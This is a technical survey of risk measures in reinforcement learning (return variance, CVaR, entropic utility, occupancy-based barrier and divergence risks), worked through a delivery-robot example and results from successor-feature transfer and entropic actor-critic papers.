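# Risk measures in reinforcement learning: return variance, CVaR, local volatility, barrier exposure and divergence from a reference

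## How the risk of a policy is defined, and what can change after training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that steers a robot or places trades, learns from the consequences of its actions. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as high as possible on average. However, a robot that usually arrives early but occasionally falls down the stairs can have the same average as one that arrives on time every day, even though most owners would not consider them equally good.

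A risk measure assigns a policy a number for how risky it is, in addition to its reward. The designer either subtracts that number from the reward or keeps it under a limit. The early measures came from finance. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain* (Zhang, Bedi and colleagues, 2020) traces the use of variance to Harry Markowitz's 1952 work on portfolios and mentions later measures built on quantiles. Other measures depend on where the agent goes, or on how far it strays from behaviour that people already trust. The measures can conflict even in very simple cases, and choosing among them is harder when people learn only after training what the agent ought to avoid.

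### States, policies and occupancy

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $p(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward $R(s,a,s')$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The transition rule, often called the dynamics, is "Markov" because its probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

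A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, and $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that it chooses $a$ in $s$. A deterministic policy always makes the same choice in the same state. The return is the total reward of one episode, with later rewards discounted:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away has about 0.37 times the weight of an immediate one. The return varies from episode to episode because the transitions, the rewards and sometimes the policy are random. Its mean is $J(\pi)$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the mean return of an agent that starts in state $s$, takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$.

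Most of what follows needs one further quantity, the occupancy: the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state and action. Chehade, Bedi and colleagues, in *TRAM*, write it as

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0}\gamma^t \,\Pr(S_t = s, A_t = a),$$

where the agent follows $\pi$ from a fixed distribution of starting states. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries add up to 1, so the occupancy is a probability distribution. There is a concrete way to picture it. Suppose that after every step someone stops the agent with probability $1-\gamma$. Then $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the last thing the agent did was to take action $a$ in state $s$. (Zhang and colleagues leave the factor out, so their entries add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Nothing of substance depends on it.)

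Expected return is linear in the occupancy. If $r(s,a)$ is the mean reward for taking $a$ in $s$, then

$$(1-\gamma)\,J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d^\pi(s,a).$$

The proof starts with the expected return, which is a sum over time steps of $\gamma^t$ times the expected reward at step $t$. That expected reward is a sum over states and actions of probability times $r(s,a)$. Because rewards are bounded and $\gamma<1$, the two sums can be swapped. The total coefficient of $r(s,a)$ is then $d^\pi(s,a)/(1-\gamma)$, and multiplying both sides by $1-\gamma$ gives the formula.

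Tasks of a fixed length need no discounting. Let $q_h(s,a)$ be the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) derives from the conservation of probability that these probabilities add up to 1 at every step. Their average over the steps is therefore also a distribution, which gives the expected share of steps the agent spends on each state-action pair. The expected return is the sum of $q_h(s,a)$ times reward over all steps, states and actions, as in *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024).

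### A delivery robot with three routes

The same small example illustrates every risk measure. A delivery robot makes a ten-step trip. There are three places (a corridor, a crossing and a side street) and three routes, and each route is one policy. There is no discounting, so the robot's occupancy of a place is the share of the ten steps it spends there.

| Route | Reward | Return | Corridor | Crossing | Side street |
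| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 1 on every step | 10 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Detour | 1.6 on five steps, 0 on the other five | 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gamble | 1.2 a step with probability 0.9; minus 0.8 a step with probability 0.1 | 12 or minus 8, mean 10 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

On the gamble route, each trip is randomly set as good or bad at the start and stays that way for all ten steps. Strictly speaking, the state should include this outcome because later rewards depend on it, but the shares by place are the same whether or not it does.

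An agent that considers only expected return is indifferent between the direct route and the gamble, and ranks the detour two points below both. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin before each trip and takes the direct route on heads and the detour on tails. Over many trips, it spends 0.6 of its steps in the corridor, 0.15 at the crossing and 0.25 in the side street, and its average return is 9. By linearity, each of these figures is halfway between those of the two routes.

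### Searching over occupancies

Linearity suggests a different way to look for a good policy: search for the best occupancy first and work out the policy afterwards. For that one has to know which tables of numbers are occupancies of some policy. The condition is a kind of bookkeeping. The time spent in a state must equal the time that comes from starting there plus the time that comes from arriving there. With $\mu_0$ for the distribution of starting states, the search becomes

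$$\max_{d \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\mu_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} d(s',a')\,p(s|s',a') \;\text{ for every } s.$$

This is a linear program, meaning it maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, and standard solvers can handle it. The policy is then $\pi(a|s) = d(s,a)/\sum_{a'} d(s,a')$, except in states the agent never visits, where it can be chosen freely.

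Zhang, Bedi and colleagues prove in *Beyond Cumulative Returns via Reinforcement Learning over State-Action Occupancy Measures* that any table satisfying the program's conditions is the occupancy of some policy. They take such a table, form the policy by division and multiply each flow equation by that policy's action probabilities. The table solves the resulting system of equations, whose only solution is the discounted series that defines the policy's occupancy.

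The tables that satisfy the conditions form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), this polytope is the convex hull of the deterministic policies' occupancies, which means that every occupancy is a weighted average of those. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner. Expected return is linear in the occupancy, so when it is the only objective, some deterministic policy is always among the best.

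The problem is convex when posed over occupancies but in general non-convex when posed over policies, which *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) calls "hidden convexity". For example, suppose that reaching a goal takes two right turns in a row. A policy that always turns right always succeeds, and one that never turns right always fails. The policy halfway between them turns right half the time, but it succeeds in a quarter of episodes, not half.

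### Risk of the return and risk of the occupancy

Most of the older risk measures are functions of the return. Return variance measures how much the total reward differs between episodes, and CVaR (conditional value at risk) is the mean return over the worst share of episodes. Zhang and colleagues proposed defining risk as a function of the occupancy instead, which is how often the policy visits each state and action, and called this kind of risk "caution". Such risks include local volatility (the variance of a single step's reward), barrier exposure (the share of time spent in a region designated as dangerous) and divergence from a reference behaviour.

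The two families really do see different things. Take two rooms, one that pays 1 a step and one that pays nothing, and an agent that starts in either with equal probability and has ten steps. If it always stays where it is, its return is 0 or 10. If it moves to a random room before each new step, its return lies between 3 and 7 in about nine episodes out of ten. Yet under both policies the agent spends half its time in each room, and the reward of a step drawn at random has the same distribution. A measure built on shares of time in the rooms treats as equal two policies that any measure of return variance would separate sharply. (The full table of states and actions does distinguish them, because the actions differ, and with the transition rule in hand one could work out the returns from it. But that means simulating the episodes; no simple formula in the entries of the table does it.)

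A return doesn't record which states the agent visited. Chehade and colleagues point out that a path with low variance can cross a dangerous region, while a safer path has more randomness of a harmless kind. If entering the region doesn't reduce the reward, the return won't reflect the difference in safety.

Another argument for defining risk on the occupancy is computational. Most algorithms in the field rely on Bellman's principle of optimality, by which the remainder of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. The principle can fail when a risk measure of the return replaces the expected return, which is called time inconsistency. Suppose a designer asks for low return variance. The best initial plan may be to waste reward after a lucky start, to bring the total back towards the mean. Once the lucky start has happened, wasting reward looks foolish. According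 to Zhang and colleagues, existing remedies such as modified Bellman equations and direct policy search cannot reach near-optimal solutions in polynomial time, even for finite MDPs. A risk measure of the occupancy avoids this difficulty because the whole plan is one point in the polytope.

An occupancy is an average over episodes, which can be a drawback depending on the danger. An agent that spends three steps in a dangerous region on every trip has the same exposure as one that spends thirty steps there on one trip in ten (for trips of equal length, without discounting).

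### Penalty or limit

There are two standard ways to make risk count. The penalised form subtracts it from the expected return:

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) - c\,\rho(\pi),$$

where $\rho$ is the risk measure and the penalty weight $c \ge 0$ sets how much return the designer will give up for one unit less risk. The constrained form keeps it under a limit $\delta$:

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho(\pi) \le \delta.$$

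For the delivery robot, switching from the direct route to the detour lowers the return by two points. Under a penalty, the switch is worthwhile only if $c$ times the reduction in risk exceeds 2. Under a limit, the robot may not take the direct route if its risk is over the limit, regardless of the two points lost by switching.

The difficulty of either problem depends largely on whether $\rho$ is convex in the occupancy, meaning that the risk of a mixture of two occupancies is never greater than the corresponding mixture of their risks. If it is, every local optimum of the penalised objective is also a global optimum. Whenever a better occupancy exists in the polytope, the straight line towards it stays inside the polytope, and the objective starts to improve immediately along that line. An algorithm that keeps taking small improving steps will therefore end up at the best solution. Zhang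 and colleagues prove that their sampling algorithm comes arbitrarily close to the optimum for convex risks, with a number of samples that grows almost in proportion to the number of state-action pairs, as it does without a risk term. A larger $c$ or a steeper risk measure increases the number of samples.

Barrier penalties and KL divergence, a common measure of how far one distribution departs from another, are convex. Local volatility is not, which can leave an agent stuck on a worse route. Suppose one route gives a reward of 1 on every step and another gives 0. Both have zero variance from step to step, so the first is better. An agent that takes the first route a fraction $x$ of the time has a mean reward per step of $x$ and a variance of $x(1-x)$, so its penalised score is $x - c\,x(1-x)$. If $c$ is greater than 1, the score falls as $x$ rises from 0. An agent on the worse route therefore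 stays there, because any small move towards the better one lowers its score. For this measure, Zhang and colleagues use a modified objective and guarantee only an approximately stationary point, where small steps no longer help.

A curved risk also means that the best occupancy may lie in the interior of the polytope, so the best policy may have to be random. Some convex goals therefore correspond to no fixed reward. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*. For any fixed reward, some deterministic policy is optimal, but for a goal such as spreading time as evenly as possible, every deterministic policy may be suboptimal. In their method, one algorithm revises the reward each round based on the occupancies so far, and another learns a policy for it. The average of the resulting occupancies converges to the solution.

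Whether the penalised and constrained forms are equivalent also depends on convexity. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show that for convex problems, under the usual conditions, there is a weight for which the constrained solution also solves the penalised problem. Without convexity there may be no such weight. In their example, the task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some limit between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where $\sin x$ equals the limit. Minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$ never gives this point, whatever the weight $c$. It gives $x = \pi/2$, which breaks the limit, for every $c$ below 1, and $x = 0$, which is more cautious than the limit requires, for every $c$ above 1.

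Even in the linear case, the right weight may not lead the agent to a policy that meets the requirements. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible in the middle area between them. From the middle it has to go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return. Tossing a fair coin at every step solves the problem exactly. Suppose instead that the agent maximizes a reward of 1 for each step in the middle and some fixed amount for each step in a region. If the amounts for the two regions differ, the agent neglects the region with the lower reward. If both are equal and below 1, it spends half its time in the middle, which leaves too little for the regions. If both are equal and above 1, it never goes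 back to the middle. If both are exactly 1, all policies get the same reward, so maximizing it doesn't favor the policies that meet the requirements. The paper's method keeps changing the weights while the agent operates, so that the agent switches between policies and meets the requirements over time.

The more common complaint about penalties is that it is hard to know what weight $c$ to choose. The weight sets how much return is worth giving up for a given reduction in risk, but it only indirectly determines the policy's final level of risk. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, a neural network had to have at least half its parameters at zero, and a systematic search for the weight took seven training runs. They recommend stating the limit and letting an algorithm adjust the weight during training, raising it when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy is below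 the limit (the Lagrangian approach). They make an exception for soft preferences, which seems right, since many people who want a cautious robot have no particular limit in mind. Another variant penalizes only the excess over the limit. *CSPO* (2026) notes that with smooth penalties of this kind, matching the constrained problem exactly typically requires the weight to go to infinity, and that large weights make training noisy and the policy overly conservative.

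All the convexity results assume that one can work with the occupancy directly, as a table. With a neural network, the designer controls the network's parameters, and the mapping from parameters to occupancy is highly non-convex whatever the risk measure. In *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic and Scherf (2025) argue that because common deep methods only make small local improvements, these methods can handle a smooth risk as well as an ordinary reward. At each round, one uses the slope of the objective at the current occupancy as the reward. Milosevic and Scherf note that Q-learning is an exception, because it relies on a Bellman equation that no longer describes the optimal policy. Their experiments are toy problems, the larger of which is a grid of 25 squares, so how well this works at scale is still open.

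### What can change after training

Someone may want to change several parts of the formulas above at deployment, when the policy is already in use. Chehade and colleagues study requirements that arrive late, such as new hazard maps, revised limits and new standards of behaviour, and they also treat the penalty weight as something to set at deployment. The dynamics can change too, for example when a floor becomes slippery or a motor wears out.

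These changes differ in how much earlier work must be redone. A new dangerous region or reference behaviour replaces the function $\rho$. The existing policies behave as before, so their occupancies remain valid and can be used to calculate the new scores. A new limit $\delta$ changes only which scores are acceptable. A different degree of caution changes $c$ and may change which policy ranks highest. A new goal changes the rewards $r(s,a)$, and each existing policy's new expected return can be calculated by multiplying its old occupancies by the new rewards and summing.

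Changing the transition dynamics changes the flow conditions and therefore the occupancy polytope, so every policy has a different occupancy even though its rule is the same. Chehade and colleagues hold the dynamics fixed in their main analysis and note that a changed transition model can require new estimates of the occupancies. Zhang and colleagues varied the dynamics in one experiment on a ten-by-ten grid. They learned a reference behaviour under one set of movement probabilities and rewards, then trained a new policy under another set, with the old behaviour as the standard.

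The best policy under the new requirement may be one that nobody trained, so scoring an existing policy does not guarantee a good one. Retraining can find the best policy, but Chehade and colleagues describe it as expensive, slow and sometimes not allowed once a model is in service. The alternatives are to prepare policies for a range of limits in advance, or to choose among frozen policies by their scores under the new risk.

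In the delivery robot example, the operator declares the crossing a dangerous region after training has ended, when all three routes are available. The rewards and the routes' average returns of 10, 8 and 10 stay the same. The direct route still spends three of its ten steps at the crossing.

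## Return variance in a robot arm given new goals

Return variance is unaffected by those three steps at the crossing. The direct route and the detour each return the same amount on every trip, so both have a variance of 0. The gamble returns 12 with probability 0.9 and minus 8 with probability 0.1. Its mean return is 10, so its variance is $0.9 \times 2^2 + 0.1 \times 18^2 = 36$.

Some people nevertheless want to control variance. In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) give the example of a fund manager who cares about the mean and variance of the fund's performance over a year. They also describe a factory process that deposits material on a surface, where the aim is to deposit as much as possible while keeping the components similar to each other.

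A robot arm's goals can change after training, which adds a difficulty. In *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, Gimelfarb, Barreto and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated arm to reach four targets, then tested it on eight others, half of them in places where it risked a penalty. Their method scores the policies it has already learned on each new goal by the mean and variance of the return. It does not search for the policy with the best possible trade-off between the two, which is a very hard problem.

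### The mean-variance objective and the entropic utility

The mean-variance objective is the penalised form with return variance as the risk measure:

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) - c\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi(G).$$

A close relative is the entropic utility, which for a number $\beta \neq 0$ is

$$U_\beta[G] = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\beta G}\right].$$

When $\beta$ is negative, $e^{\beta G}$ is largest for the worst returns, so bad episodes dominate the average and the agent is risk-averse. A positive $\beta$ makes it risk-seeking. The logarithm and the division by $\beta$ put the result back on the scale of the return, so a policy that always returns 10 has a utility of 10. (Some papers reverse the sign. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, a positive $\beta$ means risk aversion.)

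The two objectives nearly coincide when $\beta$ is small. In that case $e^{\beta G}$ is about $1 + \beta G + \beta^2G^2/2$, and $\log(1+x)$ is about $x - x^2/2$. Combining the two approximations and dividing by $\beta$ gives

$$U_\beta[G] = \mathbb{E}[G] + \frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G) + O(\beta^2).$$

The mean-variance objective is therefore the entropic utility without the last term, with penalty weight $c = -\beta/2$. With $\beta = -0.1$, the three delivery routes score as follows.

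| Route | Mean return | Return variance | Mean-variance score | Entropic utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Detour | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Gamble | 10 | 36 | 8.2 | 7.06 |

Both scores rank the direct route first. If that route is closed, the entropic utility ranks the detour above the gamble, but the mean-variance approximation reverses that order. Most of the error comes from the first omitted term, which is $\beta^2/6$ times the mean cubed deviation from the average return. For the gamble this term is $-0.96$, because its one bad outcome is so far below the mean. The two scores rank the detour and the gamble differently for every $\beta$ between roughly $-0.075$ and $-0.11$.

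Variance also counts a return above the mean the same as one equally far below it. A lucky version of the gamble returns 8 on nine trips out of ten and 28 on the tenth. It has the same mean of 10 and variance of 36, so its mean-variance score is also 8.2, while its entropic utility is 8.90.

With a strongly negative $\beta$, the approximation can score a gamble below its worst possible return. At $\beta = -2$ the gamble's mean-variance score is minus 26, although its return is never below minus 8. An agent that maximised this score would choose a certain return of minus 8 over a gamble that never returns less and usually returns much more. The entropic utility avoids this problem because it is monotone, meaning a policy that returns at least as much in every case never gets a lower utility.

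### Why return variance is hard to optimise

Dynamic programming, the standard way to solve an MDP, works backwards from the last step. It finds the best action in each final state, then the best action one step earlier, and so on. This requires that the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on what would have happened in other states. Variance breaks that condition. If $S_1$ is the state after the first step, then

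$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid S_1)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid S_1]\big).$$

The first term is an average over states, and the agent could reduce it in each state separately. The second term measures how far apart the states' mean returns are. To keep it small, the agent has to act from each state so that the state's mean return is close to the others, even when that makes the return lower.

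Mannor and Tsitsiklis give a two-step example in which the return must have zero variance. The agent can stop at once with a return of 0, or take an action that gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and then choose a second reward of 0 or 1. An agent that remembers its first reward can choose the opposite for its second, so its return is always 1. But after a first reward of 1 it has to turn down another 1, as in the earlier account of time inconsistency. An agent that sees only the current state and the time can't base its second choice on the first reward, so it has to stop at once and gets 0.

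Randomising can also help. In another of their examples, one action has a mean reward and variance of 0, a second has a mean and variance of 1, and the variance may not exceed 0.5. Always choosing the second action exceeds this limit. An agent that chooses it with probability $p$ has a mean of $p$ and a variance of $2p - p^2$, so $p$ can be as high as about 0.29.

Their main result is a proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given MDP has a policy whose mean return is at least one given number and whose return variance is at most another. A fast algorithm for this problem would also give fast algorithms for a large family of problems for which nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

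The proof builds an MDP from a well-known puzzle, which is to decide whether a list of positive whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. With probability one half, the episode ends immediately with a return of 0. Otherwise the agent passes through one state for each number on the list and chooses whether to gain or lose that number. Since half the episodes return 0, the variance is zero only if the others do too, so the gains must cancel the losses. For the list 3, 5, 8, the agent can do this by gaining 3 and 5 and losing 8, but no set of choices works for 3, 5, 9. Deciding whether a zero-variance policy exists is therefore at least as hard as solving the puzzle. Nothing in this MDP is random after the first step, and the difficulty doesn't come from having to learn the rewards and probabilities, because the agent already knows them.

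The puzzle is easy when the numbers on the list are small, and some versions of the policy problem are easy when rewards are small. Suppose rewards are whole numbers between $-K$ and $K$ and an episode has $T$ steps. The running total then has at most $2KT+1$ possible values. Treating each combination of state and running total as a new state gives a larger MDP, in which the mean return and the mean squared return are both linear in the occupancy. A linear program can therefore check whether some policy has exactly a given mean and a variance below a given limit. The running time grows with $K$ itself, rather than with the number of digits in $K$, so the method is slow when rewards are large. For policies that depend only on the time and the current state, Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that the problem is hard even when every reward is $-1$, 0 or 1.

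The variance is the mean squared return minus the square of the mean, which makes it concave in the larger MDP's occupancy. A penalty on it therefore lacks the convexity that guarantees a global optimum. Mannor and Tsitsiklis gave an algorithm that approximates the whole trade-off curve between mean and variance, but left open whether one can compute the curve exactly in a time that depends on $K$ in the same way. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still describes the problem for fixed-length episodes as lacking an efficient general method. In finance, according to *A non-zero-sum game with reinforcement learning under mean-variance framework* (2025), many studies have the investor commit to a plan at the start. Others look for an equilibrium policy, treating the investor's later selves as players in a game.

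The entropic utility avoids most of this trouble because the exponential of a sum is a product: $e^{\beta(r + r')} = e^{\beta r}e^{\beta r'}$. Rewards already received multiply every possible future by the same factor, so they can't change which continuation is best. The utility satisfies its own Bellman equation,

$$Q^\pi_\beta(s,a) = U_\beta\big[\,r(s,a,s') + Q^\pi_\beta(s',\pi(s'))\,\big],$$

and dynamic programming works again. Discounting complicates this slightly. Later rewards count for less, so the agent's effective $\beta$ shrinks towards zero as the episode goes on, and the best action can depend on how much time has passed. Gimelfarb and colleagues use policies that ignore the elapsed time and accept the additional error.

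### Scoring old policies on a new goal

Finding the policy with the best mean and variance is hard, but calculating the mean and variance of a policy one already has is not. The method of Gimelfarb and colleagues needs only the calculation. It assumes that the tasks share the same dynamics and differ only in their rewards, and that each reward is a weighted sum of features:

$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^\top w.$$

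The feature vector $\phi$ records what happened on a step, for example whether the robot picked up an object. The weights $w$ give the value of each feature in the current task. A policy's successor features $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ are the expected totals of the features when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. The mean return under any weights is $\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$, so once the agent has learned $\psi^\pi$, it can evaluate the policy on a new task with one dot product.

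The 2021 paper adds the covariance matrix $\Sigma^\pi(s,a)$ of the feature totals, which contains how much each total varies and how the totals vary together. The variance of the return is $w^\top\Sigma^\pi w$, so the approximate entropic utility is

$$\tilde Q^\pi_\beta(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w + \frac{\beta}{2}\,w^\top \Sigma^\pi(s,a)\, w.$$

On the gamble route, the two features are the number of good steps and the number of bad steps, with weights 1.2 and $-0.8$. Their expected totals are 9 and 1. Each total has a variance of 9, and their covariance is $-9$, because a trip with ten good steps has no bad ones. The formula gives a mean of $9 \times 1.2 - 0.8 = 10$ and a variance of 36, as before. If the weight on bad steps changes to $-1.8$, the same formula gives a mean of 9 and a variance of 81 without another trip. At $\beta = -0.1$, the score falls from 8.2 to 4.95.

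In a small problem, the agent can learn the covariance $\Sigma$ by dynamic programming. Let $\delta = \phi + \psi^\pi(s',\pi(s')) - \psi^\pi(s,a)$ be the change in the estimated feature totals after one step. Without discounting, $\Sigma$ is the expected sum of $\delta\delta^\top$ and the covariance from the next state onward. This holds because the policy is fixed and the changes at successive steps are uncorrelated.

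Generalised policy improvement then combines the source policies. In each state, the agent calculates $\tilde Q_\beta$ for every action and every source policy, and takes the action with the highest value. It can follow one policy in one part of the room and another elsewhere, so the combined policy may differ from every source policy.

Under the improvement theorem, the stitched policy with $n$ steps left is at most $2n\varepsilon$ worse than the best source policy, provided every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true entropic utility. The proof works backwards from the last step. Suppose that from the next step on, the stitched policy does at least as well as each source policy, apart from the accumulated error. Because the utility is monotone, a better continuation can't lower the value of the current action. Adding a constant to the return adds the same constant to the utility,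 so the errors add up. Each step adds at most $2\varepsilon$, since the agent may overestimate the action it chooses by up to $\varepsilon$ and underestimate the one it rejects by up to $\varepsilon$.

A second theorem applies when the source policies are optimal for their own tasks. It bounds the gap between the stitched policy and the best policy for the new task by $2n(\delta_r + \varepsilon)$, where $\delta_r$ is the largest difference in any single reward between the new task and the most similar old one. The old policies are therefore most useful when the new goal resembles an old one.

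Both theorems concern the entropic utility, so $\varepsilon$ includes the error of the mean-variance approximation, which can be large when returns are skewed. For the gamble, this error is $8.2 - 7.06 = 1.14$. Over ten steps, the first theorem then allows a loss of 22.8, more than the difference between the gamble's best and worst returns, so it guarantees very little. Actual losses may be far smaller, since the theorem assumes the worst error in every state.

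Gimelfarb and colleagues tried calculating the entropic utility exactly, but the exponentials often became too large or too small for the computer to represent. They also considered adding more terms to the expansion. However, the third term is much harder to calculate as a function of $w$, and they know of no closed formula for the later ones, so they would lose the quick re-scoring of old policies.

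### The trap grid, the four rooms and the arm

The paper's first example is a five-by-five grid. The agent gets 20 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step. Its chosen move succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise it makes a random one. Two types of trap end the episode. In one source task both types carry a penalty of 20, and in the other neither does. In the new task only the first type does. The source policies were optimal for $\beta = -0.1$, with one following a safe route and the other a hazardous one.

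Gimelfarb and colleagues combined these policies in two ways. Evaluating them with $\beta = -0.1$ produced the optimal risk-averse policy for the new task, which used parts of both source policies. Evaluating them by expected return alone produced a policy that was not optimal, as the researchers illustrated with 5,000 test runs of each version. The agent therefore has to take risk into account when it chooses among policies, as well as when it trains them. This example used the exact entropic utility, so it supports the improvement theorem but does not test the mean-variance approximation.

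The four-room test did use the approximation. The agent moved through a 13-by-13 grid with 18 objects of three kinds, and each new task gave each kind a random value between $-1$ and 1. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Some squares contained traps, and each step in a trap carried a 5% chance of losing 2 points and ending the episode. The researchers ran 128 tasks in sequence for 20,000 steps each, and repeated the experiment 30 times with $\beta = -2$.

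The risk-aware agent collected less reward than an agent with ordinary successor features, as expected, because some of the valuable objects were in the rooms with traps. However, its failures per task gradually declined, while the ordinary agent's rose slightly. The risk-aware agent collected far more reward than a risk-aware baseline that reused old policies without exploiting the structure of the rewards, and it failed slightly less often. When the researchers lowered $\beta$ from 0 to $-4$, the risk-aware agent's reward fell by about 25% and the baseline's by about 75%. The agents then faced 27 new combinations of object values without further training. The risk-aware agent almost always avoided the dangerous objects, but the ordinary agent did not do so reliably.

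In the Reacher test, a simulated arm with two joints had to bring its tip to a target. The researchers trained it on four targets for 200,000 steps each and tested it on eight others over ten runs. The reward on each step was 1 minus four times the distance to the target. Two of the training targets and four of the test targets each had a danger zone around them with a radius of 0.06, where every step carried a 3.5% chance of a 3-point penalty. The researchers added random noise to the arm's movements.

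These numbers were chosen so that an agent interested only in expected reward would enter the zones. An arm on the target loses an average of $3 \times 0.035 = 0.105$ in reward per step, while an arm at the edge of the zone loses $4 \times 0.06 = 0.24$. A rough estimate, using the test's discount factor of 0.9, gives an arm that stays on the target an expected return about 1.35 higher than one at the edge, and a return variance of about 1.6. The mean-variance score therefore favours the edge once $\beta$ is below about $-1.7$. The paper's rule for choosing actions in the test omits the factor of one half, which moves the threshold to about $-0.84$. The risk-averse settings in the test ran from $-1$ to $-4$, so by this estimate all of them favoured the edge.

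With risk-aware successor features, the arm usually hovered just outside the danger zone, even at targets it had never trained on, and it failed considerably less often than with ordinary successor features. On the test targets it earned far more than a risk-aware network that received the target's position as an input. But it failed slightly more often than that network at the same $\beta$, and the difference disappeared only at $\beta = -4$. The researchers suggest this is because their arm found the targets and hovered close to the danger zone, while the arm controlled by the other network often didn't find them. At $\beta = -3$ and $-4$ their method earned more reward per failure. That seems a reasonable defence, though someone who cares only about the number of failures would still have chosen the other network at most settings.

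The covariance was harder to learn with neural networks. Errors in the estimated successor features carried over into the covariance, and a network trained with the recursive formula failed to learn the correct variance. The researchers instead trained the network to learn a histogram of each feature's total, and treated the features as independent. This assumption can matter a great deal. For the gamble route, ignoring the covariance between good and bad steps would reduce the calculated variance from 36 to 18.7 and raise the score to about 9.1. The assumption probably mattered less for the arm, because each task gave weight to only two features, the distance to the current target and the failures.

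Gimelfarb and colleagues list this independence assumption as a limitation, along with the need for discounting and the restriction to policies that ignore elapsed time. They add that their approach doesn't extend easily to percentile-based measures such as CVaR, which lack the kind of expansion it relies on. Training was also slow, taking 28 to 36 hours per run compared with 6 to 8 for the single network.

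### Entropic risk with neural networks since 2025

More recent work has tried to use the entropic utility directly, without the mean-variance approximation. The main obstacle is numerical. If $\beta = -1$ and the return is 1,000, the agent has to compute $e^{-1000}$, which rounds to zero in a computer's standard number format. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, showed the effect on a simple task, balancing a pole on a cart, by training networks to predict the exponential of the return at four values of $\beta$. The predictions and the training signal shrank almost to zero when $\beta$ was negative and became extremely large when it was positive. Only one of the four values led to an optimal policy.

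They instead have the network learn the logarithm of this quantity. The training signal still contains exponentials, so they factor out the larger one, leaving a term between $-1$ and 1. They then rescale and clip the factored-out exponential. With these changes, the agent learned an optimal policy at all four settings.

They then tested the method on three simulated bodies, Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant, which earned reward for moving quickly left or right. A region on one side added zero-mean random noise to the reward. This test isolates the effect of risk aversion better than the trap tests do, because the noise doesn't change the expected reward and so gives a risk-neutral agent no reason to avoid it. Over ten runs, the new method kept the agents out of the noisy region most of the time while still earning high returns. It outperformed an earlier entropic method on all three bodies. It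 did about as well overall as a method that penalises per-step variance, and better on Ant.

Granados and Pacheco caution that their changes may not stabilise training in every setting, and that $\beta$ still needs tuning for each task. One reason is that $\beta$ depends on the unit of reward. If a designer switches from euros to cents, $\beta$ must become a hundred times smaller to express the same attitude to risk.

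Some of the difficulty remains even with better arithmetic. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) studies how much experience an agent needs to find the best policy under the entropic measure, and attributes the difficulty to the exponential amplification of rewards. A risk-averse agent's score can depend mainly on rare, very bad episodes, and the agent has to see enough of them to estimate their frequency. Other work, including *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, applies the measure again at every step instead of once to the discounted total. The best policy then no longer depends on elapsed time, but the agent optimises a somewhat different quantity.

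### When the variance reflects a danger

The variance of the direct route's return doesn't reflect time spent at the crossing, because being there doesn't affect the reward. Even a harm that lowered the reward would leave the variance at zero if it were certain to happen. If each step at the crossing wore out the wheels and lowered the reward by 0.5, the return would always be 8.5, and the damage would affect only the mean.

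Variance can still reveal dangerous places. Suppose that on one direct trip in ten a vehicle hits the robot at the crossing, and the reward for that trip falls by 20. The direct route's mean return is now 8, the same as the detour's, but its variance is 36. An agent that considers only the mean has no reason to prefer either route, while one that penalises variance takes the detour. The dangers in the four-room and Reacher tests were also random penalties included in the reward, and the variance penalty reduced failures in those tests. In Granados and Pacheco's work, the noise itself was the danger, which suits a variance penalty even better.

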